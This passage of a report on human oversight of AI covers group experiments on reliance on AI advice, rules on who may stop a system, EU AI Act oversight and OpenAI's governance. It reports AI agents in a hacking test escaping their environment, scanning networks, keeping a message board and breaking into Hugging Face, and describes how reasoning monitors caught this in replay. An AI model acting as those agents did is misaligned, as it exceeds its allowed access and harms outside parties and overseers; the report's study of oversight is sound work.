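But those warnings were about monitoring in general, and the two employees may have had nothing to do with the message board. WIRED says it is unclear why the staff who knew about the board apparently didn't tell Stuckey and other executives. OpenAI has not published the ranks of the people involved, or any message in which someone raised the board and a superior dismissed it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that the company's report contains essentially no reasoning by its employees. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research left out the earlier incidents and OpenAI's own inquiry, so it doesn't fill this gap. The published evidence doesn't show that status was the cause.

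Team boundaries explain more of what is known. One team saw the board in May, and different people were responsible for security incidents in July. OpenAI writes that recognising this kind of behaviour can take expertise from its alignment, safety, security and post-training teams (post-training is the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour). If the May team worked on training, its members might have seen the notes as an odd habit to correct in a later run, while a security engineer might have seen a break-in. The team could have kept this to themselves without fearing anyone, simply because they thought it was a matter for their own team.

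Staff may also have had no category for what they saw. OpenAI says that agents' behaviour does not always fit traditional safety or security incidents. ExploitGym made this worse because it tests how well agents can hack, so a network scan during a test could look like an agent going too far in its assigned task. This would help explain the decision of 27 June, when the responders had the facts but didn't treat them as a reason to stop. OpenAI has since begun to define which behaviours staff must escalate and who may stop a run.

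Haste fits the events of July best. OpenAI took Artifactory offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, which left little time to ask what the agents had been doing before the crash. The executives' reported reply to the two employees also points to pressure to release models on time. Haste is a less convincing explanation for late May, because even a busy team could have sent a message in the more than a month before the crash. But pressure may have made other teams less willing to listen.

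Better monitoring could have made up for some of these failures. OpenAI had systems that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. When it later replayed the incident with its expanded monitoring, the system alerted security staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI knew what had happened when it ran the replay, so the result may overstate how well the system would detect a new kind of incident.

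Missing monitors can't fully explain why the run continued, though. The security tool raised the alarm on 27 June, and responders investigated and found the message board. Another alert might have persuaded them to stop the run, or they might have judged it the same way as the first.

Several of these explanations may be true at once. The May team's messages could help show which ones apply. If its members reported the board to a manager who dismissed them, status or haste would be more likely explanations. If they discussed it only among themselves, as a quirk of training, team boundaries and missing categories would be better explanations. For the June decision, it would help to know whether the on-call staff thought the run was safe, or thought it was dangerous but doubted they had the right to stop it.

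## Groups that review or use AI advice together

When a group uses an AI system's advice to make a decision, its members have one more opinion to weigh against their own. They may trust it more than a colleague's, use it to settle an argument, or ignore it. Experiments on such groups are closer to AI oversight than studies of flight crews or grant reviewers are. But most of the participants were strangers or students, and few of the experiments gave group members different ranks.

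### Groups and individuals with the same advice

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, asked people on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to predict whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that several US states have used. Ninety-three participants decided alone, and 233 worked in 92 groups of two or three that discussed each case in an anonymous chat room until they agreed.

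Everyone first did eight practice cases and learned the true outcomes, so they could see that COMPAS was often wrong. They then judged six more cases without feedback. COMPAS was correct for 57% of the defendants in the pool for this stage.

Groups were no more accurate than individuals, allowing for chance, but they used the advice differently:

| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected the AI's prediction when it was wrong | 47% | 32% |
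| Rejected the AI's prediction when it was right | 37% | 24% |
| Made the correct final decision | 55.3% | 57.8% |

The first row matters most for oversight because it shows how often people corrected the AI's errors by rejecting its wrong predictions. Individuals rejected nearly half of the wrong predictions and groups about a third. But individuals also rejected more correct predictions. They rejected wrong predictions only 10 percentage points more often than correct ones, and groups did so 8 points more often. Discussion seems to have made people more willing to accept advice without much changing how well they could tell good advice from bad.

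Overall accuracy does not show this. COMPAS was right only slightly more often than it was wrong, so accepting bad advice cancelled most of what groups gained by accepting good advice. If the AI had been right 90% of the time and people had still accepted and rejected its advice at the same rates, groups would have been right in 72% of cases and individuals in 61%. A manager who looked only at accuracy would prefer the groups and might not notice that they let more of the AI's errors through.

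A group also takes up more people's time than one reviewer, so it is fairer to compare it with several people working separately. If three individuals had voted without talking, and their mistakes were independent, the majority would have rejected 46% of the wrong predictions and 31% of the right ones, a better balance than the real groups achieved. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because some defendants were probably hard for everyone to judge.

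The chat logs contain a possible explanation for why groups accepted so much of the AI's advice. Many groups began by discussing the AI's prediction, and in some, a member repeated it later so the others would not forget it. Some groups used it to break a deadlock. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." Deferring to the AI is a reasonable way to settle a hard case if it is usually right, but a member who has spotted a real error is then overruled unless they can persuade everyone else.

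Groups also overruled the AI at times. In one chat, a member pointed out that the AI predicted the defendant would reoffend. Another disagreed because the defendant had only one earlier offence, committed as a juvenile, and the others gave way. When groups correctly overruled the AI, their members were more confident than individuals who did the same (4.09 compared with 3.81 on a five-point scale). Chiang and colleagues suspect that groups follow the AI when everyone is unsure and overrule it when one member strongly disagrees. If so, a group is more likely to accept an AI error when the member who notices it is hesitant or easy to ignore.

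After learning the outcomes, participants divided the credit or blame among themselves, the AI and any teammates. For correct decisions, group members gave the AI a larger share of the credit than individuals did, after adjustment for the number of parties sharing it. For wrong decisions, group members and individuals did not differ significantly in how much they blamed the AI or themselves. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that groups accept bad advice because they can blame the AI.

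The one clear advantage of groups was that they were almost equally accurate for Black and White defendants, while individuals were 14 percentage points less accurate for Black defendants.

Mixing people who think differently may reduce a group's reliance on AI without helping the group decide when to rely on it. Chiang and colleagues used an earlier set of predictions to measure how much each person let a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge affect their judgement. The 13 groups whose members differed most on this followed the AI in 60% of cases, compared with 75% for the other groups, but they were not more accurate. This result is tentative because there were only 13 such groups.

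### Teams that solved puzzles

Natali, Marconi and colleagues got a more encouraging result in *Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*. They gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles and help from what looked like a chatbot. The researchers had scripted its answers, 13 right and six wrong, and made the first nine right so that the students would come to trust it.

Twenty-two of the students worked alone and the rest worked in six teams of four, although some of the published totals imply seven teams. Everyone first answered each puzzle privately. Some teams then discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's answer, and others discussed it afterward.

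Teams that saw the AI's answer before talking got 79% of the puzzles right in the end, and teams that talked first got 75%. Individuals with AI help got 69%, about the same as the AI alone (68%). Neither type of team did significantly better than the AI, which is unsurprising with so few teams.

Teams were less likely than individuals to give up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Teams that talked first did this least often, but they were also more likely to keep a wrong answer when the AI was right. Natali and colleagues suggest that a team can become attached to its own conclusion. The teams that talked first may also have run out of time, because they had only one minute to consider the AI's answer and the others had two.

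These teams resisted the AI when the groups judging defendants did not, possibly in part because the students had all committed to an answer before they saw the AI's. In the 2023 experiment, the AI's prediction was on the screen from the start, so some people may never have formed a view of their own.

The tasks also differed. Someone who has solved a logic puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, which works even when an AI confidently gives a different one, but nobody in a chat room can prove that a defendant will not reoffend. Testers can demonstrate only some faults in AI systems as clearly as the answer to a puzzle.

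Part of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured reliance. Chiang and colleagues counted every wrong prediction that people accepted, even when they would have made the same mistake without the AI. Natali and colleagues counted only cases where people started with the right answer. This second measure favours teams, because a team that starts with the right answer often has two or three members who support it, while an individual has no one else's support.

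One experiment could test the first two explanations by giving the same groups both kinds of task and asking half the groups to write down private answers first. If private answers made the difference, a company could copy the procedure at almost no cost. For now, six or seven teams are too few to outweigh the 92 groups in the larger experiment, but they show that working in a group doesn't always lead people to rely more on AI.

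### How an AI label affects what teachers correct

People's general beliefs about AI may also affect how much weight they give its advice, much as a job title can affect how seriously colleagues take an objection. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's five answers to an exercise, a list of which were correct, and a plainly wrong grade of 5 out of 10. The grade was too harsh in one version, where four answers were correct and the fair grade was 8, and too lenient in the other, where only one was correct and the fair grade was 2. About half of the teachers read that a colleague had given the grade, and the rest read that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grade.

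When the original grade was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points away from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.58 points away if they thought an AI had. The difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the colleague figure. It was 0.30 points, or 22%, after the researchers adjusted for the teachers' characteristics, subject and region. When the original grade was too lenient, it made no significant difference whether the teachers thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

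Greater respect for AI than for colleagues does not by itself explain why the teachers left harsh AI grades alone, because they did not do the same with lenient ones. Rigissa Megalokonomou offers an explanation in Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*: "When it's being strict, people read that as competence." The teachers' answers to later questions support this only in part. In the researchers' statistical analysis, perceived ability accounted for much of the effect of the AI label on harsh grades. But on average, teachers rated human graders as more able than AI in both versions. They also gave these ratings after choosing a grade, so they may have been justifying that choice.

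The effect on harsh grades was clear among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology, but not statistically detectable among their counterparts. Goulas and colleagues warn that the differences between these groups are uncertain. Still, confidence with technology looks like a poor reason to choose someone as an overseer.

In AI oversight, a harsh error would be an AI reviewer flagging a sound output, and a lenient error would be it passing a faulty one. If human overseers behaved like these teachers, an AI label would mainly lead them to accept more false alarms. Missed faults would be a problem with either label, because the teachers' grades were further from the fair grade in the lenient version (1.93 points for a colleague and 1.81 for an AI) than in the harsh one. But teachers may have their own reasons for not giving a student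 2 out of 10, so this pattern may not carry over to other kinds of review.

Although the experiment made the errors easy to find, many teachers still left some of them in place. It doesn't show what teachers would do if they could talk to one another. A colleague might point to the list of correct answers, or the group might agree that the AI must have had a good reason.

### Several AIs that agree

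Some products show people the answers of several AI models side by side, so a person can be outnumbered by them. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, studied this with 348 people from a Japanese crowdwork site. In the main part, 260 people each made 50 predictions of one type: whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their partner again. They gave a first answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs, then gave a final answer. Each AI was right 70% of the time.

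People with three advisers were more accurate than people with one on the income and dating tasks. On the income task, they were right 73.7% of the time, compared with 70.6%. People with five advisers were not significantly more accurate than people with one on any task.

In the groups with three AIs, a lot depended on whether the AIs agreed with one another:

| Task | Kept a right answer when all three AIs were wrong | Kept a right answer when two of three were wrong | Switched to the right answer when all three AIs were right | Switched to the right answer when two of three were right |
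|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 21% | 60% | 90% | 46% |
| Reoffending | 42% | 75% | 54% | 31% |
| Dating | 32% | 65% | 59% | 37% |

One dissenting AI made people much more likely to stand by a right answer, but also more likely to stand by a wrong one. When people's first answer differed from that of the AI majority, their final answers were no more accurate with a dissenter than without. With five AIs, however, one dissenter had no significant effect on whether people kept a right answer.

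The AIs disagreed without the researchers arranging it, and the cases they disagreed on were probably harder than the ones they agreed on. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from the difficulty of the cases rather than from having an ally.

It can be sensible to follow a unanimous panel. The participants' first answers were right about 64% of the time. If a participant disagrees with three AIs that all give the same answer, and everyone's errors are independent, the AIs are right with a probability of 88%. If the three AIs always make the same mistakes, they count as only one opinion, and the probability falls to 57%. The AIs in the experiment were simple models trained on the same 500 cases, so their errors probably overlapped partly, but participants had no good way to tell how much.

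A team that uses three AI reviewers to check an AI agent has the same problem. A junior engineer who disagrees with the reviewers may feel outvoted three to one, even if all three are copies of one model. Tsuchiya and Baba also warn that someone could add more AI advisers to create a false majority. A team can reduce the problem by using models from different developers and testing how often those models make the same mistakes.

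In a second study with 88 more people, the AIs had names, faces and a conversational style. This made no significant difference to accuracy or reliance, so the number of AIs that agreed seemed to matter more than how humanlike they were.

### An AI that argues against the AI

A group can also assign an AI to dissent. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) used a language model as a devil's advocate, which argues against a position whether or not the position is right. Unlike a language model, people who play this role have a place in the group and may worry about losing it.

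In one study, 350 people in 120 groups predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Each member made a private prediction, then saw an AI model's prediction. The group then discussed the case and voted. The researchers had trained the AI without data on Black defendants who had few earlier crimes. The AI was right 37.5% of the time for these defendants, compared with 62.5% for the others.

Twenty-four of the groups discussed the cases without a devil's advocate. In the rest, a language model argued against either the AI's prediction or the view most members started with. It either asked three critical questions at the beginning or responded throughout the discussion.

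Of these four versions, only the one that argued against the AI's prediction and responded throughout significantly improved accuracy. The effect was 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points if groups were right 60% of the time. The evidence is weak (*p* = 0.047). Even if none of the versions worked, there would be an almost one in five chance of at least one significant result, assuming the four tests were independent.

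The benefit also came mainly in cases that resembled the AI's training data. Groups got less help with defendants for whom the AI's predictions were usually wrong, where an overseer would most want it. This may be because the language model produced an objection to every prediction, right or wrong. An objection was therefore not evidence that the prediction was wrong, and could help only by making people look again or by giving someone who already had doubts a chance to speak.

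Members of the best-performing groups gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork. Constant challenges may have made them more aware of how uncertain their decisions were. A company that chose a review tool based on staff preference could reject the one that helped most.

### An AI that speaks for a junior colleague

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tested whether AI could help someone who is both outranked and outnumbered. They put 96 people into 24 groups of four and randomly assigned three members of each group to be seniors and one to be a junior. The groups discussed decisions such as whom to promote to team leader.

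The researchers compared ordinary discussion with two kinds of AI support. In the first, the AI read the conversation and, after every eight messages, posted a question or argument that challenged the group's emerging view. In the second, the junior could also privately send the AI an objection, which it reworded and posted as its own opinion. Because the AI also kept posting its own counterarguments, the seniors could not tell which messages had come from the junior.

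With this disguise, juniors took part more but felt less psychologically safe and less satisfied. The researchers had expected them to feel safer. When the AI posted only its own counterarguments, the atmosphere and satisfaction improved.

Lee and colleagues warn that passing on a junior member's objections through an AI may marginalize the junior further, because it hides that a person disagrees. A junior whose objection appears under the AI's name can't take credit for it or answer questions about it without revealing who wrote it. If the seniors dismiss it as just another AI comment, the junior has to stay silent or be identified. When the AI instead raises its own counterarguments, it makes disagreement seem normal without putting the junior's ideas at risk.

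An AI relay may make people more likely to voice an objection but less likely to accept one. In the earlier invented example, the domain expert had a 12% chance of completing all four steps from noticing a given fault to getting it corrected. Suppose a relay raised the chance that the expert speaks from 50% to 80%, but lowered the chance that others accept the objection from 50% to 30%. The team would hear many more objections, but the chance of a correction would still be about 12%.

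A relay for reports of AI faults would also need to pass engineers' questions back to the junior and attach evidence that others can check without knowing who sent it.

The results might differ in a workplace. The seniors in the experiment had no real power over the junior's career, so anonymity protected the junior from very little. An employee who fears dismissal might be willing to give up credit for an objection in exchange for anonymity. But junior employees might also doubt that their employer's own AI system would keep their identity secret.

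### When only a junior member sees the error

None of these group experiments tested whether a group corrects an AI's error when a low-status member correctly objects. The groups that judged defendants were anonymous and had no ranks, and the students who solved puzzles were peers. Lee and colleagues gave people ranks, but they studied psychological safety, participation, satisfaction and workload, not whether groups reached the right answer.

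Existing data could give part of the answer. In the 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues collected each member's private prediction before showing the AI's. They could find the cases where the AI was wrong and only one of the three members was initially right, then count how often that member's answer won the vote. To win, the member would need to persuade only one of the other two. The count would show how a lone correct member fares against two colleagues and an AI when nobody has a rank. However, some of these members would have been right by luck and had no good argument to offer.

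In a more direct test, researchers would plant an error in an AI's output and give evidence of the error to one team member, randomly choosing either the most senior or the most junior. They would record whether that person noticed the error, told the others and convinced them, and whether the team corrected the output. In other rounds, the output would be correct and the evidence would wrongly suggest an error. This would show whether teams are too quick to accept false alarms from senior members as well as too slow to accept correct warnings from junior ones.

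An experiment testing whether teams correct more errors when a senior member sees them than when a junior member does would have to be large. Suppose teams correct 50% of the errors that a senior sees and 35% of those that a junior sees. With one error per team, researchers would need about 170 teams of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 1,360 people in teams of four. Planting several errors per team would reduce the number of teams needed, but members might start to look for them.

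## Who may stop a system, and how the rule changes what is caught

In most of the group experiments, a person who saw an error had to persuade others before anything changed. A company can remove that step by letting one person stop the system without anyone else's agreement. In the earlier example of a domain expert, a safety researcher and a team lead, the team corrected 33% of faults. If the expert and the researcher no longer needed anyone's agreement, the team would correct 46%, even though nobody was better at noticing faults or more willing to speak up.

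People who have the right to stop a system can also use it when nothing is wrong. Decision rights, the rules on who may pause, stop, approve or resume a system, therefore affect both false alarms and missed faults, and a rule that reduces one usually increases the other.

### How many people have to object

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) examines this trade-off in organisations that choose which projects to accept. Everyone in the model sometimes accepts a bad project or rejects a good one, and how an organisation arranges its decision-makers determines how these mistakes combine.

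In the 1985 working paper that preceded the article, Sah and Stiglitz compare two ways of approving projects. In a "hierarchy", everyone has to approve a project in turn, so any one person can reject it. In a "polyarchy", a project that one person rejects can go to another, so any one person can accept it. If everyone is equally skilled, a polyarchy accepts more good projects and more bad ones than a hierarchy. "Hierarchy" here refers to the order of approvals, and its members don't have to differ in rank.

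An AI developer could create a polyarchy by accident. If a product team can take a rejected release to other reviewers until one approves it, a single lenient reviewer is enough to let a faulty system through.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extend the model to committees that accept a project if enough members approve. The same mathematics works for objections. If *n* reviewers each object with probability *p*, independently of one another, and it takes *k* objections to stop a release, the chance of a stop is

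∑ C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where the sum runs from *j* = *k* to *j* = *n*, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* reviewers out of *n*.

Suppose three reviewers each independently flag 40% of real faults and 10% of sound systems. All three miss a fault with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%, so at least one flags it 78.4% of the time. At least two flag it with probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or 35.2%, and all three with probability 0.4³, or 6.4%. The last two columns of the table show the expected results for 1,000 releases, 100 of them faulty.

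| Who can stop a release | Real faults caught | Sound systems stopped | Faulty releases stopped (of 100) | Sound releases stopped (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 78.4% | 27.1% | 78 | 244 |
| A majority | 35.2% | 2.8% | 35 | 25 |
| All three together | 6.4% | 0.1% | 6 | 1 |

A majority vote of the three reviewers catches fewer faults than a single reviewer, who catches 40%. Each reviewer is more likely to miss a fault than to see it, so those who miss it usually outvote anyone who sees it. But a majority vote reduces false alarms, from 10% for a single reviewer to 2.8%.

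The best rule depends on how bad a missed fault is compared with a needless stop. If one release in ten is faulty, letting any one of three reviewers stop a release does less harm than a majority vote when a missed fault is more than about five times as bad as a needless stop. Requiring all three to object makes sense only if a needless stop is worse than a missed fault.

In the 1988 model, a majority vote is best when members are as likely to pass a bad project as to reject a good one, and accepting every project unscreened would break even. A minority should be able to block a project if members tend to pass bad ones and unscreened projects would lose money on average. The three reviewers meet the first of these conditions, because they pass 60% of faulty systems and reject only 10% of sound ones.

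Sah and Stiglitz also show that as a committee grows, the number of approvals it requires should rise, but by less than the number of people who join. The number of objections needed to block a project should therefore rise too. If any one of ten reviewers like the three above could stop a release, they would catch 99.4% of faults but halt 65.1% of sound systems. If stopping a release took two objections, they would catch 95.4% and halt 26.4%. That is about as many false alarms as three reviewers who can each stop a release alone, with many more faults caught, but it takes seven more people's time. The gain would be smaller if the reviewers shared blind spots.

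Reviewers may also become more or less strict when the rule changes. According to Sah and Stiglitz, people whose approvals someone else will recheck should be less strict than people who decide alone, because several very strict screens in a row would block too many good projects. But reviewers can relax too much. If any one of the three could stop a release, but each relied on the other two and flagged only 20% of faults, together they would catch 49% instead of 78%.

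### Faults that only one specialist can see

The table assumes that all reviewers are equally likely to notice a given fault. A majority rule lets more faults through when only one reviewer has the knowledge to notice them.

Suppose one of the three is a security engineer who flags 90% of security faults. The other two can't tell a system with a security fault from a sound one, so they flag either 10% of the time. For other faults and for sound systems, all three flag at the same rates as before.

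If any reviewer can stop a release, the team catches 91.9% of security faults. Under a majority rule, it catches 17.2%, nearly all because a colleague happens to object along with the engineer, perhaps to something harmless. If the colleagues never raised false alarms, the majority rule would let every security fault through.

A company could instead let the engineer stop a release alone and require both of the others to agree before they can stop one:

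| Who can stop a release | Security faults caught | Other faults caught | Sound systems stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer | 91.9% | 78.4% | 27.1% |
| A majority | 17.2% | 35.2% | 2.8% |
| The engineer alone, or both others together | 90.1% | 49.6% | 10.9% |

This rule keeps nearly all the benefit of the engineer's knowledge and produces well under half as many false alarms as the first rule. However, the company must know in advance which specialist it needs. Giving this power to a security engineer, for example, does little to catch faults that only a psychiatrist would recognise.

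These figures are also based on the assumption that reviewers vote without talking to each other. The choice of rule matters less when the specialist can quickly show colleagues the fault.

A right to stop a system may also be hard to use. A junior engineer who halts a launch alone takes all the blame for a false alarm, instead of sharing it with a majority who voted the same way. If fear of that blame keeps the engineer quiet about doubtful cases, the team will catch less than the table suggests.

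### Who has to prove what

Even if one person can stop a system, the organisation has to decide what happens when nobody is sure whether anything is wrong. It can let the system run unless the objector shows it is dangerous, or halt it unless the operator shows it is safe.

Most objections fall between these two standards of proof. In an earlier example, where 5% of outputs had a fault, objections from all three members of a team raised the chance of a fault only to 32%. Those objections would not stop the system if the objectors had to show that a fault was likely, but they would if the operator had to show that a fault was very unlikely.

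A team that could put numbers on the possible harms would do better to stop whenever the chance of a fault is greater than

*C* / (*C* + *M*),

where *C* is the harm of a needless stop and *M* is the harm of a missed fault. If a missed fault is 20 times as bad, the team should stop at anything above about 5%. This threshold is much closer to making the operator prove safety than to making the objector prove danger.

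The loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 shows what can happen when objectors carry the burden of proof. During launch, a piece of foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Analysts found the strike on the launch film the next day. It was larger than any seen before, and the film did not show what damage it had done, so the head of their group asked a manager for military pictures of the wing in orbit. On the sixth day of the flight, a contractor's manager made a second request, and the engineer Rodney Rocha made a third on behalf of the team assessing the damage.

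The following day, a Defense Department representative began to look for suitable equipment, but the shuttle programme's managers called off the search and nobody took the pictures. As Columbia returned to Earth, hot gas entered the damaged wing and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

Accident investigators found that managers had reversed the usual requirement to prove that a situation was safe. Engineers had to prove that the strike endangered the flight before managers would try to get pictures, but the engineers needed those pictures to assess the damage.

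Managers also asked who wanted the pictures instead of considering whether the request made sense. Rocha had sent his request through the engineering department, where his team felt more comfortable, rather than the mission's chain of command, so managers assumed that the engineers would like the pictures but the flight did not need them. A tile expert they trusted had told them that any damage would be a maintenance matter, and they did not seek another opinion. The most senior safety representative at NASA headquarters left the programme's managers to decide whether to get the pictures.

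The engineers made mistakes too. Their software predicted damage deeper than the wing's protective tiles, but they thought it was overestimating. At a meeting on 24 January, managers heard that the strike did not threaten the flight, and they barely discussed the engineers' uncertainty. Letting any engineer stop the mission might have made no difference, because no one was certain enough to do it. The engineers needed the right to order an inspection. The equivalent in an AI company would be a tester's right to demand more tests, or the records of what an agent did, without first showing that the agent is dangerous.

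Delay also mattered, because if the engineers had proved the danger some other way, the proof might have come too late to use. NASA later concluded that another shuttle, Atlantis, might have rescued the crew if managers had known about catastrophic damage before the seventh day of the flight.

Columbia had supplies for about a month and had to come down eventually, while an AI developer can usually postpone a release, so it is easier to ask the developer for proof of safety. But foam had hit shuttles on many earlier flights without destroying one, and investigators of a disaster don't count the worries that came to nothing. Nobody can prove that an AI system is safe in every possible use, so a rule that puts the burden of proof on the operator has to specify what evidence is enough. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI decided that good test results were enough.

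### The European rules

The EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The AI specialists in Britain's NHS, who had the knowledge but few senior posts, show why requiring both expertise and authority is useful.

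The article leaves open how much authority is necessary. A hospital might let a radiologist disregard a single AI-written report but allow only a manager to suspend the tool. The radiologist could then correct individual errors but could not stop the tool from making more.

Article 14(5) applies the two-person rule to systems that identify someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face on camera. Both people have to confirm a match, so either can block the action, and the burden of proof is on those who want to act. If each person independently rejects 40% of false matches and 10% of true ones, the pair will reject 64% of false matches and 19% of true ones.

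According to the European Commission, the requirement for a second check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where it is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a refused asylum claim, so the exception may remove the check for some of the people who need it most.

The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the law moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education and law enforcement, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The new date also covers remote biometric identification, which is on the same list. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 as the start date for AI built into products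 that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

### Are two people of unequal rank two checks?

A second person adds a full check only if they would reject a match the first has accepted. When either person can block a match, deference weakens the check if the first approves and the second has doubts but goes along.

The figures from the earlier disagreement between a senior engineer and a junior reviewer give a rough idea of the loss. In that example, the junior yielded in 45% of disagreements and the senior in 29%. Suppose each now catches 40% of false matches before hearing the other's view:

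| How the two people check | False matches rejected |
|---|---|
| Neither knows the other's verdict | 64% |
| The senior checks second and knows the junior's verdict | 57% |
| The junior checks second and knows the senior's verdict | 53% |
| The second person always agrees | 40% |

When the junior checks second, the pair are about as effective as one and a half independent checkers. A junior who always agreed would add only a second signature, which could make a false match look better supported than it was.

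Article 14(5) helps by requiring separate checks by two people who both have the necessary authority. On a natural reading, a junior whose refusal the senior can overrule lacks that authority. But the text doesn't specify whether the second person may know what the first decided, or how an organisation should protect a junior who keeps disagreeing with the boss.

Equal rank would not guarantee two independent checks either. Two senior officers who look at the same confidence score from the AI may make the same mistake. An organisation could measure how much its second checker adds by planting false matches. If the first person passes 60 out of 100, an equally skilled and independent second person should reject about 24 of those 60. If the second person rejects only five when the first is a superior, but 20 when the first is a peer, rank is probably the reason.

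### Who decides at OpenAI

Release decisions at OpenAI involve the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leaders and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The advisory group, made up of safety leaders from different parts of the company, assesses what the most advanced models can do and whether the safeguards are adequate. It also oversees the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. OpenAI says that the group makes recommendations to the leadership and that the board committee provides independent oversight.

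A right to recommend against a release is weaker than a right to stop it, because the group still has to persuade the leaders. Status and burden of proof therefore matter as much as they do in any other team. The committee's power to intervene could change this, but only if the committee hears about the disagreement in time.

Outsiders also have trouble telling who holds these rights. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that OpenAI had brought all its safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, whose leaders serve one-year terms. The company named the chair, Sandhini Agarwal, but its updated framework did not list the members. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so divided between teams that "I could never really tell what we had promised". This is one person's account, but staff who don't know what the company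 has promised can hardly enforce it.

The same article reported that OpenAI had spread its preparedness work, such as testing for catastrophic risks, over several teams. In 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reportedly dissolved the Preparedness team itself and gave its duties to other groups, according to OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*. That source is an AI-generated summary of news coverage, so the details are uncertain. Specialists inside product and research teams may notice faults earlier than a separate team would. But they may report to managers who want to ship the product, and there may be no one responsible for combining their findings.

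The break-in also led OpenAI to write more specific rules for stopping its own experiments. Its automated monitors now cover training and testing, and it aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something worrying. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people who answer can end the experiment. If the safety, security and research teams can't conclusively determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

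This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. On 27 June, the on-call staff had traced a network scan to AI agents in a test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Under the new rule, uncertainty about the danger would not justify continuing. The scan was real, so whether the staff could have called the alert false depends on whether "false" means the agents did nothing unusual or nothing dangerous.

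The rule could also make status matter less. It takes less courage to pause a run because the 30 minutes are up than because a colleague's explanation sounds weak, since following an instruction doesn't challenge the colleague personally.

OpenAI's description doesn't cover what happens if the teams disagree. If all three have to be satisfied that an alert is false, any one of them can cause a pause. If a majority decides, the other two teams can outvote the security team even when only the security team understands the alert.

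Frequent false alarms would make the rule harder to maintain. Suppose two of every 100 serious alerts are real, and the teams can clear 80% of the false ones in time. They would pause about 20 harmless activities for every two dangerous ones. A half-hour delay to a small test matters little, but stopping a large training run could be expensive, and staff might start to clear alerts on weaker evidence.

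OpenAI was still building a system to end tests automatically if nobody answers an alert when it described the plan. It also planned to clarify who may pause an activity, isolate a system, notify people outside the company or approve a restart. The right to approve a restart can matter as much as the right to stop, as OpenAI's quick restart of its tests in July showed.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

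Decision rights also matter when a person misuses a system that is working as intended. Barrientos's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* reports that in June 2025, about a dozen OpenAI employees saw that a ChatGPT user was writing about violent scenarios involving guns. Some reportedly wanted the company to alert the Canadian authorities, but its leaders decided that the activity did not meet their threshold of a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm. OpenAI banned the account instead. In February 2026, the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school.

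If this second-hand account is right, staff noticed the danger and spoke up, and the company acted, but not as some staff had asked. The leaders had the right to decide, and those who wanted to call the police had to persuade them. The account doesn't show whether the leaders gave the warning less weight because of who raised it, or would have made the same decision if a vice-president had raised it.

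One reason for a high threshold is to limit false alarms. If only one in 500 accounts that reviewers find alarming belongs to someone who will attack people, reporting them all would expose 499 other users to the police for each attacker, and those users have no say in the decision. Another reason is that a dozen worried employees are not a dozen independent checks, since they were presumably reading the same conversations and talking to one another.

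But a threshold that requires an imminent risk may be impossible to meet from a chat log alone. Like the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia's wing, the staff may have needed outside help to get the evidence that would have justified asking for that help. For instance, OpenAI's staff may not have known that the police had previously seized guns from the user. A company could lower its threshold for consulting an independent specialist in violent threats but keep a high one for giving the police a user's name.

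### The case for a chain of command

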